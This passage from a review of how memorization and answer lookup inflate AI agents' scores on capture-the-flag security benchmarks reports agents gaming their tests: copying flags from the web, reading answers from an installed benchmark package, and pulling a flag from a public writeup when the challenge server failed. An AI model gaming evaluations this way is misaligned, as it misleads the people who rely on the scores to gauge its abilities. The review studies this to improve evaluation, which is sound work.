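Singh chose what the models saw, while *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for existing exposure to test questions in four public base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers.

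The results varied widely between models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The study covered 20 test sets, none of them a CTF collection, so it gives no estimate for Cybench or InterCode-CTF. But the variation suggests that a single correction for memorization, applied to every model, would be badly wrong for some of them.

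The researchers also recalculated the scores with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. As estimates of performance without exposure, the adjusted scores could be too low, because a capable model would have solved many of the reproduced problems anyway, or too high, because the adjustment misses items that a model remembers imperfectly.

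### Asking for the flag outright

A simpler test for CTF challenges is to ask the model for the flag without letting it solve the challenge. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the descriptions of 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver must work out how a compiled program behaves. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 7.4% of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (two flags) and 25.9% in part. No model gave an exact flag for any of the 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

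Opus 4.7, working as an agent with tools, solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges and about 48% of the NYU ones. The flags it could recite therefore account for very few of its solves. The partial matches are harder to interpret because flags often contain a phrase that fits the theme of the challenge, and a model may guess some of the words from the description.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) used a similar check outside cybersecurity, on tasks in which an agent must reproduce results from astrophysics papers. The researchers took away the agent's ability to run code and made it submit its best guess for each task. GPT-5 got about 2% right and Gemini 2.5 about 6%. The researchers warn that such rates are not a strict upper limit on contamination.

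That warning applies even more to CTF challenges. A model that remembers which attack works but needs tools to carry it out would score zero on a test of bare recall. Asking only once can also miss memorized text, since Hayes and colleagues recovered far more of it with repeated attempts than with one. These tests are good at ruling out the crudest form of memorization, a large store of complete flags, but they provide little evidence about remembered methods.

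### Adding web search

Researchers can control whether a model looks up solutions more easily than whether it remembers them. *CTFusion* added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner hands tasks to other agents, and tested it with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The tests allowed three attempts at each challenge and about $3 per attempt. With web search, the success rate rose from 12.59% (68 solves out of 540) to 24.07% (130 out of 540).

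A review of the logs found 71 "cheating attempts". The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a writeup to solve the challenge in the other eight.

Copied flags may not explain the whole gain from search, although the 63 cases of copying almost match the 62 extra solves. If every case was a separate, successful solve, removing them would leave 67 solves, close to the score without search. But the researchers call them attempts, and they don't give results for each challenge with and without search. An agent may have copied a wrong flag, copied the same flag in two attempts, or copied one for a challenge it would have solved anyway. In any of these cases, ordinary web research must have contributed some of the gain.

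There is little evidence that ordinary research helped. In one challenge, the agent read general material about CTF techniques and then found the weakness itself. The researchers say the search contributed to the solve, but plain D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without searching.

The prompt also steered the agent toward published answers by requiring every plan to begin with a web search. Its example plan included researching "techniques and solutions" for that type of challenge. The researchers reply that human players also start by searching for related techniques and cases. That is fair, but contestants in a live competition can't find writeups for challenges that have just been released.

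In one run, the agent got the flag without a writeup. It installed the software package that accompanies NYU CTF Bench, found that the package gave access to the flags, and read the one it needed.

By contrast, CAISI found only four web-assisted solves on Cybench, none by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also in the web-search experiment. The instructions may explain much of the difference. CAISI had not forbidden agents to look up flags or walkthroughs, whereas the modified D-CIPHER had a dedicated search tool and instructions to use it first. The two groups also used different challenges. How often agents look up answers seems to depend at least as much on the test conditions as on the model, so a score from an agent with internet access is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

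CAISI has since tightened its rules for cyber tests. It now lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because they often have legitimate reasons to, such as reading documentation or using an online database of factored numbers. This is a sensible compromise, although the NYU package shows that letting agents install software can give them access to the answers.

A model can also look up a solution as a last resort. Milner and colleagues describe a Cybench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the challenge's server, so it turned to the competition organizers' public code repository and found a writeup that included the flag. The run ended in a solve, although the broken test environment should have made it fail.

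Agents sometimes find the flag in the test environment too. All six models that Milner and colleagues tested recovered the flag for Robust CBC because the environment exposed it directly. None carried out the attack that every model tested in 2024 had failed to complete. This was neither a large gain in skill nor memorization, though someone who saw only the scores could mistake it for either. Across Cybench, 31% of the flags that agents recovered lacked adequate support in the log, compared with 9% on CTFTiny, another collection of CTF challenges.

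### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Outside researchers can't remove a writeup from a trained commercial model, but they can tell the model not to use it. *CTFusion* changed only D-CIPHER's prompt, adding an instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge" and told the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

| Model | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 | 17 of 180 |
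| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) |

They conclude that a significant portion of D-CIPHER's success on the test probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions, but the experiment is too weak to support this.

First, a model may be unable to follow an instruction to forget. It can't shut off its knowledge of writeups separately, and that knowledge may shape its first idea about a challenge even if it never explicitly recalls a writeup. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of the model Kimi K3.1 that found a similar problem on command-line tasks. The model stated hidden grading rules that nobody had given it, and it kept following them even after the auditors edited the task to contradict them. If a model can't set aside what it remembers even when the task contradicts it, a general request to forget may do little,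 and the drop in score would then understate the effect of memorization.

The instruction may equally suppress knowledge that the agent is allowed to use. Everything a model knows about ciphers, debuggers and web servers is pre-trained knowledge. The researchers meant to rule out only information about the particular challenge, but a model could easily interpret the wording more broadly and so avoid a standard attack or give up sooner. The drop would then overstate the effect of memorization.

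Testing the same instruction on new challenges, where there are no solutions to remember, would help to separate these possibilities. If scores fell there too, the instruction would be suppressing ordinary skill. The team was already running the same agents in live competitions, but it reports no such test. The instruction was also meant to discourage agents from looking for solutions online, so even a real effect of exposure might not come from memory.

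Chance alone could also plausibly explain the drop. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 8.6.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both versions attempted the same challenges and easy ones tend to be solved either way. Statistical significance in a paired comparison depends on how many of the 360 results changed. A net loss of 14 would be significant at the usual 5% level if about 50 or fewer changed, but not if many more did. The researchers report only totals, so readers can't check this. Publishing the result for each challenge would settle the question without new runs, though it would not show why the agent solved fewer challenges.

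### What transcripts miss

Many of these findings come from transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what an agent wrote and did. CAISI uses several language models to review each transcript and combines their verdicts. It tuned these models to flag too much at first and had people check the results, because it considered false alarms easier to fix than missed cases.

The reviewers became much more reliable on CTF challenges once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Flags appear in so many odd places that a legitimate solve can look like a shortcut to a reviewer who has no solution to compare it against. But publishing solutions for reviewers also makes them available to future models. CAISI suggests that test makers could share solutions only on request.

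Treating every apparent lack of understanding as a sign of recall would wrongly accuse some agents of cheating, because a reviewer can miss evidence that an agent understood a program. Benkraouda and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents had understood each program they were analyzing, and compared its judgments with those of an experienced reverse engineer. The two agreed 88% of the time. In six of the seven disagreements, the human saw understanding that the model had missed.

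Even careful human review can miss recall. Milner and colleagues had people examine all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning. They judged that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine, with one leaked, one guessed and one unclear. But a model that remembers an answer can still write a convincing derivation, and the reviewers could judge only the written reasoning. If the model had in fact recalled all 115 of those flags, recall would account for about 12% of the 1,056 recovered flags instead of 1%. That is an extreme assumption, but even the 12% figure leaves out cases where a remembered method led to a real attack.

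Direct questioning can reveal memorized material that doesn't appear in a model's ordinary work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. While solving them, the model stated what appeared to be hidden grading rules on nine of 63 tasks, or 14%. When the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning and asked it to list its instructions, it stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, or 52%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses that an automatic judge accepted, and a model may know a rule without using it. Still, a reviewer who had only the ordinary transcripts would have missed most of these cases.

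The problem is likely to grow as models do more of their reasoning out of sight. Some developers withhold the full reasoning from users, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. A reviewer may then see a correct command with no explanation of where the idea came from.

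## Comparisons with live and unpublished challenges

Researchers test agents on held-out challenges, whose unpublished solutions a model can't recall or look up, and compare the results with scores on old challenges. If the two sets are equally hard, a lower score on the held-out set suggests that exposure to solutions has inflated the old score. The main problem is matching the difficulty, and few comparisons do this convincingly.

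### Three kinds of held-out challenge

| Design | Blocks memorization? | Blocks lookup? | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live competition | Yes | Yes, while the event runs | For lookup, when writeups appear; for memorization, with models trained after that |
| Challenge newer than the knowledge cutoff | Yes, for that model | No | With the first model that has a later cutoff |
| Private set | Yes, while it stays secret | Yes, while it stays secret | When the challenges leak |

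Live competitions give strong protection against memorized or looked-up solutions for a day or two. Agents can even search the web freely, because no writeups exist yet. But testers get only one chance, because an agent could look up solutions in a rerun after the event.

Testers can rerun challenges newer than the cutoff as often as their budget allows, provided the agent has no internet access. This design relies on accurate dates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a developer may have private access to material before its release, so a model may be exposed to it before the public date. Testers also have to check which challenges are eligible for each model and keep collecting new ones.

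Private sets have no fixed expiry date, so AISI and Irregular could use theirs for token-budget sweeps. But outsiders can't check how hard or original the challenges are. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test built from published material is contaminated from the start. Their example is a genomics test based on published case reports, but a private CTF challenge adapted from an old competition would have the same flaw.

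### CTFusion's five live competitions

The most direct comparison comes from *CTFusion*, which entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. All the agents shared one team account to avoid filling the scoreboards with extra teams. A proxy server sent the organizers only the first correct flag for each challenge and kept a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success didn't close the challenge to the others.

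The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. They ran the same six model-agent pairs on 180 published challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They measured pass@3 and limited each attempt to about $3. All three models' stated knowledge cutoffs are before the live events.

| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Live | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.44% (35) | 9.66% (17) | 2.0 |
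| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.44% (26) | 5.11% (9) | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.22% (22) | 5.11% (9) | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.56% (19) | 5.11% (9) | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.22% (31) | 6.82% (12) | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.78% (23) | 5.68% (10) | 2.2 |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% | 2.3 |

The numbers in parentheses are solved challenges. For the live events, they are calculated from the percentages by assuming that the five competitions had 176 challenges in total, since every percentage then matches a whole number of solves.

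Every pair did at least twice as well on the published challenges, and chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap of 8.2 percentage points. The six pairs attempted the same challenges, so their results are not independent. But even if all six had always succeeded or failed together, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 14 points.

Difficulty is a much more serious alternative explanation. As a control, the researchers used the weights that the website CTFtime gives competitions based on participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6, and the competitions in NYU CTF Bench averaged 31.6. The researchers conclude that the live events were harder on average, though in a broadly similar range.

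This control is crude because each weight describes a whole competition rather than individual challenges. It also doesn't account for the mix of categories. On NYU CTF Bench, the agents solved about 27% of miscellaneous challenges but only 5% of forensics challenges, so a different mix could change the average by several points even if exposure stayed the same.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate difficulty from contamination, and they call their analysis suggestive, which seems right. Their control suggests that the live events were harder, which could explain some or even all of the gap. Their experiments with web search and with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge also don't show how much of the gap comes from memorization.

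### Whether EnIGMA's advantage depends on exposure

The same results allow a difference-in-differences calculation. EnIGMA did better than D-CIPHER with the same models. If the gain from its setup relies on remembered solutions, it should be larger on the published challenges.

| Challenges | D-CIPHER | EnIGMA | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12.6% (68 of 540) | 16.3% (88 of 540) | 3.7 points | 1.29 |
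| Live | 5.3% (28 of 528) | 7.2% (38 of 528) | 1.9 points | 1.36 |

difference-in-differences = 3.7 − 1.9 = 1.8 points

Measured as an absolute difference, about half of EnIGMA's gain over D-CIPHER on the published challenges appears to depend on exposure to published solutions. But EnIGMA solved about 1.3 times as many published challenges as D-CIPHER and about 1.4 times as many live ones, so its relative advantage was no smaller without published solutions. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on whether the gain is measured as a difference or a ratio.

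The data are also too sparse to support either reading. If every result is independent, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells:

√(0.126 × 0.874/540 + 0.163 × 0.837/540 + 0.053 × 0.947/528 + 0.072 × 0.928/528) ≈ 2.6 points

The 95% interval for the 1.8-point effect runs from about −3.3 to 6.9 points. EnIGMA's advantage on live challenges totals ten solves, eight of them with GPT-4.1 and none with Claude. The ratio of 1.29 on published challenges is 0.95 times the live ratio, but the 95% interval for that comparison runs from about 0.55 to 1.66. A study would need roughly eight times as many challenges, or about 1,400 of each kind, to distinguish an effect of 1.8 points from zero.

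These intervals are approximate. Both agents attempted the same challenges, which probably reduces the true uncertainty, but the three models also attempted the same challenges, which may increase it.

The spending limit might have affected the comparison too. *CTFusion* describes EnIGMA's runs as long and exploratory. On NYU CTF Bench, 58% of EnIGMA's failed attempts ended at the $3 limit, compared with 34% for D-CIPHER, which more often got stuck in a program that never finished. With a larger budget, EnIGMA's advantage might have changed on both sets.

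### A larger scaffold effect on new challenges

Larger differences between scaffolds are easier to detect. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 17 challenges from a 24-hour university competition. The organizers had written every challenge for the event, with help from a security firm. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a budget that rose from $3 to $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

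| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, changing only the agent raised the number of challenges solved from 3 to 12 out of 17. Although the set is small, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The challenges had no public solutions, so this result is good evidence that better elicitation can raise scores substantially without exposure to solutions. Palisade's experiments on InterCode-CTF could not show this.

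The gain depended on the model. With Haiku 3.5, the best agents solved only two more challenges than the worst. Tang and colleagues attribute the stronger agents' success to longer-term planning and free use of the terminal. The weaker agents relied on fixed or custom tools, and the NYU agent couldn't maintain an interactive web session.

If the original scaffold holds newer models back as much as the Cybench agent's poor result suggests, the better tools that Anthropic used may explain a good part of the rise in Cybench scores since 2024. However, the size of the effect may differ on Cybench's own challenges, and Tang and colleagues did not run the same 12 combinations on a published set.

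### Agents against human teams

In live competitions, AI systems can be compared with the hundreds or thousands of human teams that attempt the same challenges. Anthropic entered Claude in several events during 2025. Palisade instead opened AI tracks at two HackTheBox competitions, where outside developers competed to get the best performance from the models (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). Later that year, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered GPT-5 in three more events (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025).

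| Competition, 2025 | AI entrant | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, the best of seven agents | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, the best of four agents | 20 of 62 | 859th of about 8,100 |
| PlaidCTF | Claude | None | Unranked |
| DEF CON qualifier | Claude | None | Unranked |
| Airbnb's invitational | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
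| ASIS qualifier | GPT-5 | Not specified | 25th of 368 active teams |
| CorCTF | GPT-5 | Not specified | 49th of 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | GPT-5 | Not specified | 43rd of 518 |

Claude also solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans in March 2025. Three weeks later it solved none at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of the human teams also solved none. Difficulty can therefore change a live score by far more than the eight points that separate the live events from NYU CTF Bench.

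The scaffold mattered here too. Palisade's adaptation of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans but only 5 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its setup to do. CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on it, solved 20 of the 62.

Ranks can make an entrant look stronger than its number of solves does. GPT-5 beat at least 90% of the active teams in each of its three events but solved only ten challenges in total. It also had some human help. The Palisade researchers pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used a coding agent, and when a ChatGPT solution failed, they sent back the error message.

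By 2026, AI was common among the strongest teams. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved about eight gigabytes of data, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organizers in person to give something away. An agent that Macaulay's team built for a beginners' university competition solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports that an autonomous system from the company Tenzai finished ahead of more than 99% of human participants across a set of competitions.

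The best human teams have sometimes stayed ahead. At HackTheBox's NeuroGrid competition in November 2025, a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). But comparisons with human teams are becoming harder to interpret. In HackTheBox's 2026 benchmark event, 17 of the top 25 teams had their own agents. An agent that finishes in the middle of such a field may be losing mainly to people using similar agents.

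### What high live scores rule out

Anthropic and Reworr and colleagues both say that new challenges exclude memorization. They are right about exact solutions, so strong results on live challenges show that agents capture at least some flags without recalling or finding someone else's answers.

Live scores alone don't show how much exposure inflates scores on published challenges. An agent that solves 60% of the challenges in a live event might also solve 60% of equally hard published ones, which would mean no inflation, or 90%, which would mean inflation of 30 percentage points.

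In late 2024, agents scored 72% and 95% on InterCode-CTF, which uses old picoCTF tasks. In the live picoCTF 2025 competition, Claude solved 78% of the new challenges, including some at expert level. The comparison is rough because the models and setups were different and an Anthropic researcher passed some of the challenges to Claude by hand, but it makes it hard to attribute most of the InterCode-CTF scores to memorized flags.

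Petrov and Volkov provide a second check, apparently unintentionally. They chose the difficulty of the AI vs. Humans challenges so that Palisade's own agent, which they had tried on older HackTheBox-style tasks, would solve about half. In the competition it solved 14 of 20. If memory had greatly inflated its results on the older tasks, it would probably have solved fewer than half of the competition challenges. This is weak evidence against a large effect of exposure, because there were only 20 challenges and the calibration was informal.

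### Splitting a test at the knowledge cutoff

Researchers can also split one test by date and compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. The early comparison of Claude 3 on the 2022 and 2023 CSAW finals used this kind of split, but with only 30 challenges. Larger comparisons use real software vulnerabilities instead of CTF puzzles.

*CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 vulnerabilities from open-source projects. The agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must create an input that triggers it. The researchers split the set into vulnerabilities from before and after each model's cutoff, for the four models with more than 50 in the later group.

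*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) used 100 Linux kernel bugs from Google's KernelCTF program, many of which have public writeups and attack code. The agent had to trigger each bug without internet access, using the patch that fixed it as a guide. The researchers tested two model settings, Medium and XHigh.

| Test and model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 (−7.7 to 6.5) |
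| Open-source projects, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 (0.0 to 8.2) |
| Open-source projects, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 (−5.4 to 5.0) |
| Open-source projects, o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.4) |
| Linux kernel, Medium | 48.3% (28 of 58) | 45.2% (19 of 42) | 3.0 (−16.8 to 22.8) |
| Linux kernel, XHigh | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 52.4% (22 of 42) | 6.2 (−13.5 to 26.0) |

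The studies' tests found no significant difference for any of these models, but the intervals, calculated here from the published counts, are wide. The data can't exclude an effect of 6 points, which would account for half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the older vulnerabilities. The kernel results are compatible with a drop of more than 20 points.

The kernel comparison is better controlled than most. The researchers checked that race-condition bugs, which are much harder to trigger, made up about 24% of both groups, and that the main types of memory error were similarly common. When they reran the XHigh setting on the full set without changing anything, its score fell from 56% to 52%. A 6-point drop at the cutoff is not much larger than this 4-point difference between identical runs.

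The kernel study could underestimate the effect of exposure for two reasons. First, it dates each bug by its patch, but the writeup may have come out later, so some bugs in the "before" group may have had no public solution when the model's training data ended. Second, the agent received the patch, which already reveals a good deal of what a remembered writeup would supply. Removing only the accompanying commit messages lowered XHigh's score from 56% to 39%, so the information in the prompt mattered. Memory could matter more on a CTF challenge, where the agent starts with less information.

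Success rates may also fail to reveal memorization. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing kernel crashes, using January 2025 as the cutoff. The model's patches were nearly identical to the developers' own more often when the bug had been fixed before the cutoff, which suggests some recall. Crash repair is a defensive task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to CTF challenges. A similar comparison could still be useful there, for example to check whether an agent's exploit resembles a particular published writeup more closely than other valid solutions do.

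Splitting tasks by training cutoff can leave very few that are newer than the cutoff. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), the tasks newer than the models' cutoffs covered only three distinct vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.5, one of the models tested, had no officially stated cutoff, so the researchers couldn't classify its tasks. They state that their split is not decontaminated.

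### New challenges with familiar solutions

None of the three held-out designs prevents soft contamination, in which a new challenge closely resembles old ones. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination.

Macaulay and colleagues found signs that familiarity with published material helps agents in live competitions. Agents now reliably solve easy and intermediate cryptography challenges built around well-known attacks, mainly by adapting a published attack to the details of the challenge. In web security, challenges with no published precursor have stayed hard for agents the longest, but they become easier once somebody publishes a write-up. These conclusions rest on observation and a few interviews, which don't measure how much familiarity helps.

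Triple Flavor, a snakeCTF challenge that GPT-5 solved in 24 minutes, is a new puzzle that combines familiar parts. It encrypts a message in three layers, each with a five-character key. Guessing all three keys at once would take about 2^78 tries. GPT-5 chose a message that produced two identical blocks after the first layer, so combining their outputs canceled that layer out. It then tried every key for the second layer, stored the results in a table, and tried the third layer's keys until one produced a match. This "meet-in-the-middle" method needs only about 60 million tries per layer.

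Both steps use standard facts about encryption, but the model still had to identify them as relevant and combine them in the right order, which most people would call skill. Similarly, some of the fastest human players at AI vs. Humans told Petrov and Volkov that they did well because they already knew the standard techniques for such problems.

An agent's live score already includes any gain from soft contamination, which is familiarity with common patterns, so the gap between published and live scores can measure only the additional benefit of having seen the specific solution. If a new challenge is almost a copy of an old one, the gap may not show even that benefit, because the agent can use the old solution on both.

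New challenges may also come to resemble old ones less over time. Tang and colleagues advise organizers to add challenges that require complex interaction, which current agents handle poorly, and Macaulay and colleagues propose other designs that are hard for language models to solve. If organizers follow this advice, agents will score lower in live events even if exposure does not affect their scores on old tests.

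## Rewritten versions of public challenges

Live and unpublished challenges rule out a remembered solution, but they may also be harder than the older public ones. Rewriting a public challenge mostly avoids this difference in difficulty. The tester changes how the challenge looks, keeps its weakness and the way to exploit it, and runs the same model on both versions. If the model scores lower on the rewritten version, it may have been relying on something the rewrite removed.

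Dynastic, the letter-shifting puzzle from Cybench, has functions named to_identity_map and from_identity_map. Those names might lead a model trained on a writeup to reproduce the answer from memory. A tester can rename the functions without changing the letter shift or the flag. A tester can also encrypt a new flag with the same program, so that a memorized flag is wrong.

| What the tester changes | Memory it can detect | Memory it misses |
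|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Recognition of the challenge from its wording | Recognition from the code, recall of the method |
| Names and layout of the code | Recognition of the challenge from its code | Recognition from the description, recall of the method |
| Keys, numbers and flag | Recall of the flag or of intermediate results | Recall of the method |

Testers cannot use a rewrite of this kind to detect a remembered method, because the rewrite has to keep the method the same. Changing the method too would produce a new challenge, and the tester would again have to match its difficulty to that of the old one.

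### Evolve-CTF

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, ran a large test of this design. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, edits a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does. It can make four kinds of change:

- rename the variables, functions and classes
- insert one kind of clutter, such as loops that never run, conditions that are never true, unused functions or irrelevant comments
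- combine all four kinds of clutter
- obfuscate the program with PyObfuscator, which renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the file

Combining these changes gives 24 versions of each challenge, including the original. The researchers used 16 challenges, two from Cybench (including Dynastic) and 14 from InterCode-CTF. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran four of them with two reasoning settings, for a total of 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on every version, with up to three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. Each score below therefore comes from 1,040 runs.

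| Version | Solved (90% interval) | Solved, leaving out three trivial challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% (96.7 to 99.3) | 98% |
| Renaming | 97.3% (95.8 to 98.9) | 97% |
| Combined clutter | 64.0% (58.9 to 69.2) | 56% |
| Renaming and combined clutter | 55.7% (50.3 to 61.1) | 45% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% (22.8 to 33.9) | 12% |

The three trivial challenges require little more than running a supplied script. The edits preserve the script's behavior, so it still reveals the flag however obfuscated its code is. Nearly every model solved every version, in many cases without trying to undo the obfuscation. These challenges add almost 19 points to each overall score. The last column excludes them, on the assumption that the models always solved them.

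### What survival under renaming shows

Renaming lowered the score by 0.7 points, well within the uncertainty. Inserting a single kind of clutter also hurt performance fairly little, with scores ranging from 88.5% for loops to 97.0% for comments. The models evidently did not need familiar names to solve these challenges, which counts against the idea that they succeeded mainly by recognizing surface features of the code.

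The result provides much less evidence about harder challenges. Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that models could already solve, since making an impossible task more confusing would teach them little. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI reliably solved 19 of the 20 InterCode-CTF challenges with Python solutions, but only 2 of the 18 from Cybench. The researchers dropped the unsolved ones, along with several from InterCode-CTF that their tool could not process or check.

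This choice made sense for a study of robustness, but it removed the challenges on which a remembered hint could matter most. Most of the remaining challenges come from a benchmark on which Turtayev and colleagues had already scored 95% in 2024. A model that can solve an easy challenge from scratch will pass the renaming test whether or not it also remembers the solution.

The obfuscated versions provide some evidence, apparently unintended, about whether models had memorized flags. Honarvar and colleagues don't mention changing any flags, and edits that preserve a program's behavior would normally leave them the same. The task descriptions probably stayed the same too, since the edits apply to the code. A model that had memorized a flag could therefore have recognized the challenge from its description and submitted the flag without reading the code. Yet the models solved only about 12%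 of the obfuscated versions outside the trivial group, and at least some of those solves came from decompressing the program. Unless models had memorized flags but didn't submit them, memorized flags can explain few of the solves on the original versions.

### Why the steep drops do not show memorization

The falls to 64% and 28% seem to have happened because the models ran out of budget before reaching an answer, rather than because they lost a memorized solution. In the logs for the whole experiment, 97.9% of failed runs ended at the token limit, 1.1% ended after three wrong flags, and the other 1% hit a limit on messages.

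With the combined clutter, the agents also made nearly twice as many tool calls, 8,776 compared with 4,440 on the original versions. Renaming alone left the total almost unchanged at 4,535. Much of the increase came from commands for searching and displaying parts of a file. The agents used grep, a text-search command, 1,786 times on the cluttered versions, although it wasn't among their ten most common tools on the originals.

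Obfuscation could also use up the token budget when a model's first attempt to undo it failed. In one run on an encryption challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly saw that the program was compressed, but its unpacking script had a syntax error. The model tried several other approaches before it wrote a working version, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish. In another run, its first script worked, and it solved the challenge fairly easily.

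Renaming lowered scores more when the code was already cluttered. It took 8.3 points off the score for combined clutter, compared with 0.7 points off the original. Evolve-CTF draws the new names from much the same sources as the names in its inserted code, so renaming makes the real code look more like the clutter. That makes the lines that matter harder to find, even for a model that has never seen the challenge, so the larger drop is not clear evidence that the models had been relying on familiar names.

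None of this rules out memorization. A model whose memorized shortcut no longer worked might also search until it ran out of tokens, and its log would end the same way. With a single fixed budget, a test that rewrites challenges can't separate the effect of losing a memorized solution from the effect of added work.

### The same versions at several budgets

Running the same versions at several token budgets would help to separate the two. Suppose a model usually solves a challenge with 20,000 tokens, and the clutter makes the work 12 times as long. It now needs 240,000 tokens, so with a limit of 200,000 its score falls from near 100% to near zero. With a limit of 500,000 it would recover. In general, if rewriting multiplies the tokens needed by a factor c, and S(t) is the success rate with a budget of t tokens, then:

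S for the rewritten version at budget t = S for the original at budget t/c

The rewritten version's curve would have the same shape as the original's but lie further to the right, and would eventually reach the same height. If the model could solve some challenges only by recognizing them, the curve would level off at a lower height.

Honarvar and colleagues accept that some failed runs might succeed with a larger budget, but they chose their limit partly to control costs. A follow-up could test the original, the cluttered version and the renamed and cluttered version of the 13 nontrivial challenges in 2,535 runs, about a tenth of the study's 24,960, though each run could cost more. Researchers could plot the part of each curve below 200,000 tokens from the token counts of the existing successful runs.

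The tester also needs to apply the same edits to unpublished challenges, because raising the token budget alone would not distinguish lost recognition from added work. A remembered hint can save tokens, so a model that lost it might still solve the challenge with a larger budget. If clutter multiplied the tokens needed by 4 on unpublished challenges and by 10 on public ones, the additional factor of 2.5 would estimate how much the lost recognition increased token use. This assumes that the edits add the same proportion of work to both sets.

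Unpublished challenges are also needed because some rewrites remove information that models can't easily recover, however large their budget. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) kept a vulnerability the same but added steps before it, such as a login session and a series of business rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 7 of 9 tasks in their plain form and none with most of the extra steps added. Two other models got up to 500 turns on the harder versions and solved one each.

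In a larger experiment, Wan gave three models a list of the available web addresses and parameters, and they solved 12 of 90 tasks. When the prompt also explained the workflow, they solved 76. The vulnerabilities were the same in both conditions, so an inability to recall memorized solutions cannot explain the low score. The models mostly lacked information about the steps. Wan also randomizes surface details each time a task restarts, and describes this as a way to reduce exposure but not as proof that a model hasn't memorized the task.

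### New titles and descriptions

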